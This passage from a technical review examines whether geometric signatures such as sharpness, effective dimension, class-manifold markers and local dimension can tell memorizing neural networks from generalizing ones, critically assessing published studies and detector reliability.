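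This is weak evidence of memorization followed by generalization, because the program mostly matched stretches of four tokens or fewer. Agreement with it indicates knowledge of common short phrases, which also helps with new text. Accuracy on a set of science questions also rose during both phases. The weaker directions remained necessary after compression. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 84% to 23%, whereas removing those ten left it at 85%.

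Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model, where compression occurred only if some tokens were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. Compression may therefore reflect how a model fits rare tokens into a limited number of dimensions. They describe their findings as mainly correlational. The effective rank of OLMo-2 7B may also have begun to rise again late in training.

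### Generalizing first and memorizing later

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports the reverse of grokking in very small transformers trained on artificial languages without weight decay. One language had 60 words, ten in each of six categories. Every sentence contained one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, with a word from category U at the beginning or the end.

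The known grammar sets a calculable limit on how well a network can predict sentences without memorizing any. A network that assigns equal probability to every word needs 6 log₂ 60 = 35.4 bits per sentence. One that has learned the grammar but memorized no training sentences needs log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.9 bits, since the grammar allows two million equally likely sentences. Getting below 20.9 bits on training sentences requires storing information about which sentences were in the training set.

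At first, the loss on training and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits. In the two larger networks, it then kept falling on training sentences but rose on unseen ones. This effect was strongest in the largest network. The smallest network's predictions stayed close to the grammar throughout. Because the training set contained half of all possible sentences, memorizing it perfectly would reduce the loss by only one bit per sentence on average.

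Wang and colleagues examined the geometry using a second language, in which words from category M always came before words from N, and words from P before words from Q. They gave the networks artificial embeddings from the line between the average M embedding and the average P embedding. Early in training, the networks predicted an N word for points near the M end and a Q word for points near the P end, with a smooth change between them. This pattern later disappeared in the largest network. That network no longer predicted an N word even for the average M embedding, although it usually still did for real M words.

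The networks in this experiment went through their training set about 4,000 times, far more often than language models usually do, so the late stage may never occur in ordinary pretraining. The early stage resembles Stephenson and colleagues' finding that image networks learned true classes before shuffled labels.

The two accounts of language models seem to put memorization and generalization in opposite orders, but they use "memorization" differently. Li and colleagues count knowledge of short word sequences as memorization, while Wang and colleagues would count much of that knowledge as generalization, because knowing that N words follow M words also helps with new pairs.

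### What can be memorized or general

The network that Doshi and colleagues trained without weight decay both memorizes and generalizes. Its accuracy is about the same on its training set and on correctly labelled new sums, so the gap between them doesn't reveal the memorization. Feldman's score for single examples would reveal it. If the network applies the rule it learned to any sum left out of training, a correctly labelled sum scores about 0 and a mislabelled one about 0.99, for an average of about 0.35.

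The distinction between memorizing and generalizing can also apply to individual neurons, as the removal experiments in that network show, but in the transformers of Du and colleagues, one neuron contributed to both the rule and an exception. Whether the graph networks memorized or generalized depends on the behaviour in question. They recalled individual links, but they used the same embeddings to find paths that were not in their training data.

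## Whether a signature can serve as a diagnostic

Suppose a researcher receives a trained network and wants to know whether it stores its training examples or follows a rule. A geometric quantity can answer this if five premises hold:

1. The quantity differs between known memorizers and known generalizers.
2. Nothing else produces the difference.
3. The difference carries over to new tasks and architectures.
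4. The researcher can read the quantity without test data or knowledge of the solution.
5. The quantity reveals the network's method and not only its accuracy.

A quantity that fails some of these may still do a narrower job, such as picking out which generated images to check for copying.

### Known memorizers and known generalizers

Many of the quantities in the previous sections differ between memorizing and generalizing networks, but researchers usually obtain a known memorizer by shuffling labels. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) warns that this changes the dataset artificially, so conclusions drawn from such networks may not apply to typical ones. Most networks in use probably combine rules with stored exceptions, whereas a network trained only on shuffled labels has no rule to find.

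Comparing memorization and generalization on the same data largely shows whether a signature can tell them apart. Stephenson and colleagues grouped the same images by true label and by shuffled label within one network, and grokking takes a network from memorizing to generalizing on one training set. Several signatures pass at least one of these tests, but neural collapse on the training set does not, because it looks the same under true and random labels. Some signatures can therefore distinguish the two extremes, but they are of little use for a network like that of Doshi and colleagues, which learned both modular addition and many wrong answers, because neither "memorizer" nor "generalizer" would describe it correctly.

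### Changes that leave the function intact

If a quantity depended only on whether a network memorizes or generalizes, it would have the same value in two networks that work identically. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that sharpness, meaning high loss curvature, fails this requirement. Because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, multiplying all the weights entering a ReLU layer by α and dividing all the weights leaving it by α keeps every network output the same. Each hidden unit also switches on for the same inputs as before, so it would be odd to say that the network works differently.

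The smallest example has one weight on each side of the ReLU:

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)

Let the training set contain one example, x = 1 with target 1, and let the loss be ½(f(1) − 1)². Every pair of positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fits the example perfectly and computes the same function of x. The largest curvature of the loss at such a fit is w₁² + w₂², which in this example equals the squared weight norm.

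| w₁ | w₂ | Weight norm | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

In a larger network, the curvatures along the incoming weights shrink by a factor of α² and those along the outgoing weights grow by α². Dinh and colleagues proved that, for a network with one hidden ReLU layer, any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent minimum with arbitrarily high curvature. A generalizing network can therefore be sharper than a memorizing one while its outputs stay the same. They also showed that every minimum is infinitely flat under an older definition, which measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays below a set level. That definition therefore can't rank networks.

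Maximal data dimensionality, D*, passes this test, because multiplying every hidden vector by α leaves it unchanged.

D* is also unchanged by a more general transformation. Two linear layers with no activation function between them compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ keeps the product the same but changes the hidden vector from h to Ah. D* is a leverage score, and an invertible map leaves leverage scores unchanged because the search for the best direction still covers the same set of ratios. The weight norm and plain sharpness generally change, since multiplying by α is the special case A = αI.

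Several other quantities computed from activations change too. If two examples have hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A keeps the first but moves the second to (1, 1), their ordinary data dimensionalities fall from 1 each to 0.5 and 0.8, while D* stays at 1 for both. Effective dimension, which Kazanskii used to measure how many directions share the variance, also changes. It is 2 when the variance is split equally between two directions, and stretching one of them tenfold lowers it to 1.02. A can do this even in a ReLU layer, where it can't mix the units but can scale each by its own positive factor.

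Passing the test isn't enough to make a good signature, since the D* curve on MNIST was nearly the same before and after training.

Weight decay makes extreme rescalings unlikely, so comparing the weight norm or sharpness of networks trained with it may still be informative. If the first layer's weights are multiplied by α and the second's are divided by α, the weight decay penalty is proportional to α²‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²/α², which is smallest when the two rescaled layers have equal norms. Dinh and colleagues showed that sharpness can't by itself explain generalization, but experiments are needed to determine how well it tracks generalization in ordinary networks.

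### Training settings as a common cause

Jiang and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind. They trained more than 10,000 image networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven settings such as depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. They tested how well each of 40 measures ranked the networks by the gap between training and test accuracy. Many norm-based measures did badly, and some ranked the networks in reverse. Sharpness-based measures did best overall.

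The study also showed that a ranking can easily mislead. A measure that recorded only a network's depth would have had a rank correlation of 0.362 with the generalization gap, because depth affects generalization. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed the correlation among networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure then scored 0.11.

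Later work was less favorable to sharpness. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued that averaging hides failures, so they judged each of 24 measures by the kind of change it handled worst. Across 1.6 million pairs of experiments, no measure did better than chance by this standard. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of settings. Most measures handled changes in training set size well, but all struggled with changes in width and depth.

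*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested versions of sharpness that don't change when a network's weights are rescaled, which fixes the flaw Dinh and colleagues had found. These measures correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training set. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that networks trained with regularization (techniques such as weight decay that discourage overfitting) often end up sharper than networks trained without it and still generalize better.

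A worst-case standard is harsh because it rejects a measure that fails only when width changes, even though that measure could still compare networks of the same width. But someone who receives a network often doesn't know how its developers trained it, so they can't tell which comparisons are reliable.

### New tasks, unknown solutions and methods

There is little reason to expect a signature to mean the same thing for every task and architecture. The suitable shape is a ring for modular addition but a line for ordinary addition. The scale of a quantity can also depend on the architecture. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives the example of a product of L weights, all equal to 1. The product is 1 for any L, but its largest curvature is L − 1, so a curvature threshold chosen for ten layers would be wrong for fifty.

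Reference networks can restore the scale, as they can for the weight norm. But they help only to the extent that the new network resembles them, and they still require test data, though at an earlier stage.

Such hidden requirements are also the main objection to the claim that a signature can be read without knowing the right answers. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network's key frequencies, Stephenson and colleagues needed the true labels, and Prakash and Martin needed labelled test data to tell harmful correlation traps from useful ones. D* and the persistence of loops in the embeddings require neither labels nor test examples, but they are harder to interpret. A high D* can also mean that an image is unusual, and a missing loop can mean that the task has none.

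Finally, a quantity may track test accuracy closely without revealing which method a network uses. Clock and Pizza networks use different methods but can have similar rings and equally perfect accuracy. The method can also change while the quantity stays the same, as it did when Truong and colleagues held the weight norm fixed during grokking. Interventions are the best way to address this problem. Stephenson and colleagues rewound a late layer, and Doshi and colleagues removed selected neurons. Both used the geometry to find where the answers were stored, which no accuracy score could have shown.

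### Choosing between whole models

The most practical evidence for whole models concerns transfer to new classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 with many settings. All the networks had more than 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognize classes the network had never seen.

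They described the class manifolds by a relative of the capacity theory that Stephenson and colleagues used. If N is the number of dimensions at which the classes are still separable half of the time after a random projection, then

N = P · D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

where P is the number of classes, D their effective dimension in this theory, R their radius, and Ψ a "utility" between 0 and 1 that falls towards 0 as the clouds shrink to points. Networks with low D and Ψ on the original classes did worse on the new ones. Test accuracy on the original classes was a weak guide. This fits Hui and colleagues' finding that a network whose classes have collapsed has thrown away distinctions that another task may need.

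Chou and colleagues then applied the two markers to public ImageNet models whose developers offer an older and a newer set of weights. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 architectures, the markers favoured one set. Over nine new datasets, this choice was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time across all 20 architectures examined.

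That success depends heavily on the choice of models. The markers favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The markers were right in seven more, all because of one architecture, WideResNet. Eight of the 14 architectures belong to a single family, RegNet, and for the largest vision transformer the markers were right on only one of nine datasets. The markers also work only for comparing networks of similar accuracy, because untrained networks have a very high dimension too.

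*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared the effective dimension of the final representation with accuracy. Across 52 ImageNet classifiers, higher dimension went with higher accuracy. In the test on CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was 0.75 after adjusting for model size. Across eight language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, higher dimension went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96.

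The number of classes could explain the reversal. If K equally common classes collapse to evenly spread points, those points have an effective dimension of K − 1. A good classifier with 1,000 classes should therefore spread its representations over many directions, while a good classifier with two should put them almost on a line. The most accurate language model in the comparison had an effective dimension of 1.27. If so, the measure partly reflects how close a network is to the ideal for its task, and the same value can be good or bad depending on the task.

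Yadav argues that the relationship is causal, because adding noise to the hidden vectors raised the effective dimension and lowered accuracy. But noise damages a network whatever it does to the dimension. In one network, the dimension rose by 219 and accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, while in another the dimension rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points. Removing all but 16 of 512 directions lowered the dimension and left accuracy almost unchanged. A further correlation of 0.69, across 15 larger language models, is between effective dimension and another geometric quantity calculated from it, and doesn't involve accuracy.

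### Following a training run

A signature that changed before test accuracy could tell developers whether to keep training. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes the ratio of two averages over the last hidden layer of a transformer:

ILDR = (mean squared distance between class means) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own class mean)

Golwala raised a flag when the ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and counted a network as having grokked when its accuracy on held-out examples passed 95%. For multiplication modulo 97, the flag came before grokking in all eight runs, by 950 steps on average with a standard deviation of 250. On a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, it came 14,800 steps before grokking. With more training data, the flag gave no advance warning. It came 500 steps after grokking when the network trained on 40% of the table, and at the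 same time as grokking at 50%.

Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from these runs, because every network that trained without interference went on to generalize. Xu's commutator defect is a reason for caution, since it rose early in runs that grokked and also in runs that never did.

The lead is also of limited use because ILDR needs labeled held-out examples, which are all a developer needs to measure accuracy. In a test with five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the flag was 7.1%, 31.6%, 35.2%, 36.5% and 99.3%, compared with about 1% for guessing. A developer who watched for accuracy to rise above chance, instead of waiting for it to reach 95%, would have had a warning at nearly the same time. Golwala also lowered the weight decay when the flag appeared, which delayed grokking from about 5,600 steps to 16,300. This doesn't show that the timing of the flag matters, because there were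 no runs with the same change at other times.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a monitor that works on a real language model. They studied OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. A text's pathway is the list of experts that process it from layer to layer. They compared pathways by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another. They also measured how smoothly the experts selected for a text change from one layer to the next.

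After the loss on a group of training texts had levelled off, the pathways of different texts kept becoming smoother and more alike. Measures of smoothness and similarity both correlated strongly with scores on mathematics, programming and other tests, with absolute correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Training loss correlated with these scores weakly or in the wrong direction. The two measures would be easy to monitor because they use only training texts.

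The evidence comes from one training run with ten saved versions, and the correlations cover only those saved after scores had begun to rise. The published rank correlations are consistent with four to six versions and one tie. With so few points, any two quantities that change steadily over time will correlate almost perfectly. Pathways were very similar at the start of training, before the model had learned much, so a low distance between them can mean either that the model generalizes or that it has barely trained. The paper counts a text as memorized when its loss is low and stable. However, OLMoE saw most texts only about once, and the researchers acknowledge that the model can have low loss on a text before training on it, which other work would call generalization.

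### Judging single outputs

*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "manifold memorization hypothesis", which predicts when a model will copy training images. A model's local dimension at an image is the number of independent ways it can vary its output around that image, such as by changing the colour of a wall or the angle of a face. The real data also have a local dimension there. If the model's is lower than the data's, the model has overfitted, and if the model's is zero, it can only reproduce the image. If both are low, the model has learned the data correctly but will still copy. A request for Hokusai's *Great Wave* leaves any model few ways to vary its output, and duplicates in the training set have the same effect.

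The distinction matters because more varied data can fix overfitting, while duplicates have to be removed from the training set. The theory also covers partial copies, in which a model keeps the layout of a training image but varies its colours. A search for the nearest training image by pixel distance can miss these copies.

On CIFAR-10, two image generators had a lower estimated local dimension at memorized images than at others. The two groups overlapped, because plain images with simple backgrounds also have a low dimension. Ross and colleagues compared 86 memorized images with several thousand others on Stable Diffusion and again found lower values for the memorized ones. An older measure, how much the text prompt changes the model's prediction, seemed to separate the groups better, but unlike the local dimension, it requires the caption. Nobody can estimate the dimension of the real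 data at this scale, so the local dimension can't be used to distinguish the two causes of copying.

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster detector based on the same idea. It uses the effective rank of the Jacobian, the table of how each entry of the predicted noise responds to each entry of the noisy image. With singular values σᵢ, the effective rank is (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ². Near a stored image, the model counteracts a change in any direction, so all the singular values are about equally large. If the model leaves changes in k of the d directions uncorrected, about k singular values are close to zero and the effective rank is about d − k. A high effective rank therefore corresponds to a low local dimension.

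The detector estimates this rank near the end of image generation. On models trained on 4,096 photographs of faces, it caught 89.8% of memorized images, with false alarms on 11.4% of the others. On rectified flow, a related kind of generator, it caught only 40.3%, with false alarms on 6.5%. Following the singular values through the whole generation process raised the detection rate for rectified flow to 78.9%, but took 38 seconds per image instead of 0.06. Jaziri and colleagues also reduced copying by reversing each update along the most sensitive direction, which cut the share of memorized images from 51.6% to 7.6%.

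Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, extended the question to text by taking 150-token passages from the training data of four GPT-Neo models and estimating each passage's intrinsic dimension from its token vectors. Website boilerplate scored about 2 and a description of a town in Malawi about 9. The models recited low-dimensional passages more often when the passages had fewer than ten copies in the training data, but dimension made almost no difference for passages with hundreds of copies.

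The vectors came from BERT, a different language model, so the result describes the texts, not the internal state of the models that reproduced them. It could help predict which passages are at risk of being memorized. It can't show whether a given model has memorized a given passage, because the estimate would be the same for a model that was never trained on it.

### When memorized examples are rare

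Accuracy figures from balanced tests overstate how reliable these detectors' alarms are when few images are memorized. Suppose 1 in 1,000 generated images is memorized, and a detector catches 95% of memorized images and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 images, it catches 95 of the 100 memorized ones and wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct.

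In general, if a share p of examples is memorized, the detector catches a share r of those, and false alarms occur on a share f of the rest, the share of correct alarms is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to published detection rates, assuming that they hold outside the tests in which the researchers measured them.

| Detector | Caught | False alarms | Alarms right if 1 in 1,000 is memorized | Alarms right if 1 in 10 is memorized |
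|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 5% | 1.9% | 68% |
| Spikiness, Stable Diffusion (Zhang and colleagues) | 96% | 1% | 8.8% | 91% |
| Effective rank, diffusion (Jaziri and colleagues) | 89.8% | 11.4% | 0.8% | 47% |
| Effective rank, rectified flow (Jaziri and colleagues) | 40.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 41% |

If 1 in 1,000 images is memorized, a detector that catches 95% of them would need a false alarm rate below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be right. Applying a second detector with the same error rates as the first to the 5,090 alarms would raise the share of correct ones to 27%, if the two detectors' errors were independent. That is doubtful for these measures, since a plain image can score as memorized on several of them.

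A weak detector can still save work. In the example, someone who can compare an image with the training set would have to check 5,090 images instead of 100,000 and miss five of the 100 copies. But it would be a poor basis for telling an artist that a model had copied a picture, or for blocking outputs automatically.

### Held-out tests, perturbed inputs and extraction

A geometric signature is worth using as a diagnostic only if it improves on simpler methods. A held-out test is hard to improve on for checking whether a network works on new examples from a known source, because it measures this directly and its statistical error is easy to calculate. In the experiments of Chou and colleagues, the held-out test was also the best predictor of accuracy on images with added noise, changed brightness or coarser pixels, although it did not always work. Their geometric markers were useful for new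 classes, but not for these altered images.

Changing a network's inputs can give some evidence of whether it memorized answers or learned a rule. A network that has learned modular addition should give the same answer to 17 + 40 and 40 + 17, while a lookup table that contains only one of them would do so only by chance. Researchers can also change the names or numbers in a word problem. They need to know how each change should affect the answer, but they don't need access to the weights. A network can pass because it stored both versions, and one that learned a correct rule can fail because the change interferes with applying it.

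The most direct test of memorization in a language model is to try to extract training text, the recitation test that Arnold also used. A long exact match is strong evidence if the text is hard to guess, and one can check this by comparing it with unseen passages. The test misses close paraphrases, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized the passage. It also requires candidate passages, which an outsider may not have.

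Geometry is most useful where these methods lack information they need. Nearest-image search and extraction both need the training set for comparison. If it is secret, a detector based on local dimension can still rank a model's outputs for closer inspection, even without captions. If the future task is unknown, as with public image models, testing on the original classes can be the wrong test. The shape of the class manifolds may then help to choose between models of similar accuracy.

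A geometric signature can also help after simpler methods have detected memorization. Suppose developers find through extraction that a model recites private text, and they want to remove the text without retraining the model. Another extraction attempt won't tell them which weights to change. Merullo and colleagues' ranking of weight components by curvature offers a way to choose them, and the developers can check the result by running the extraction test again.
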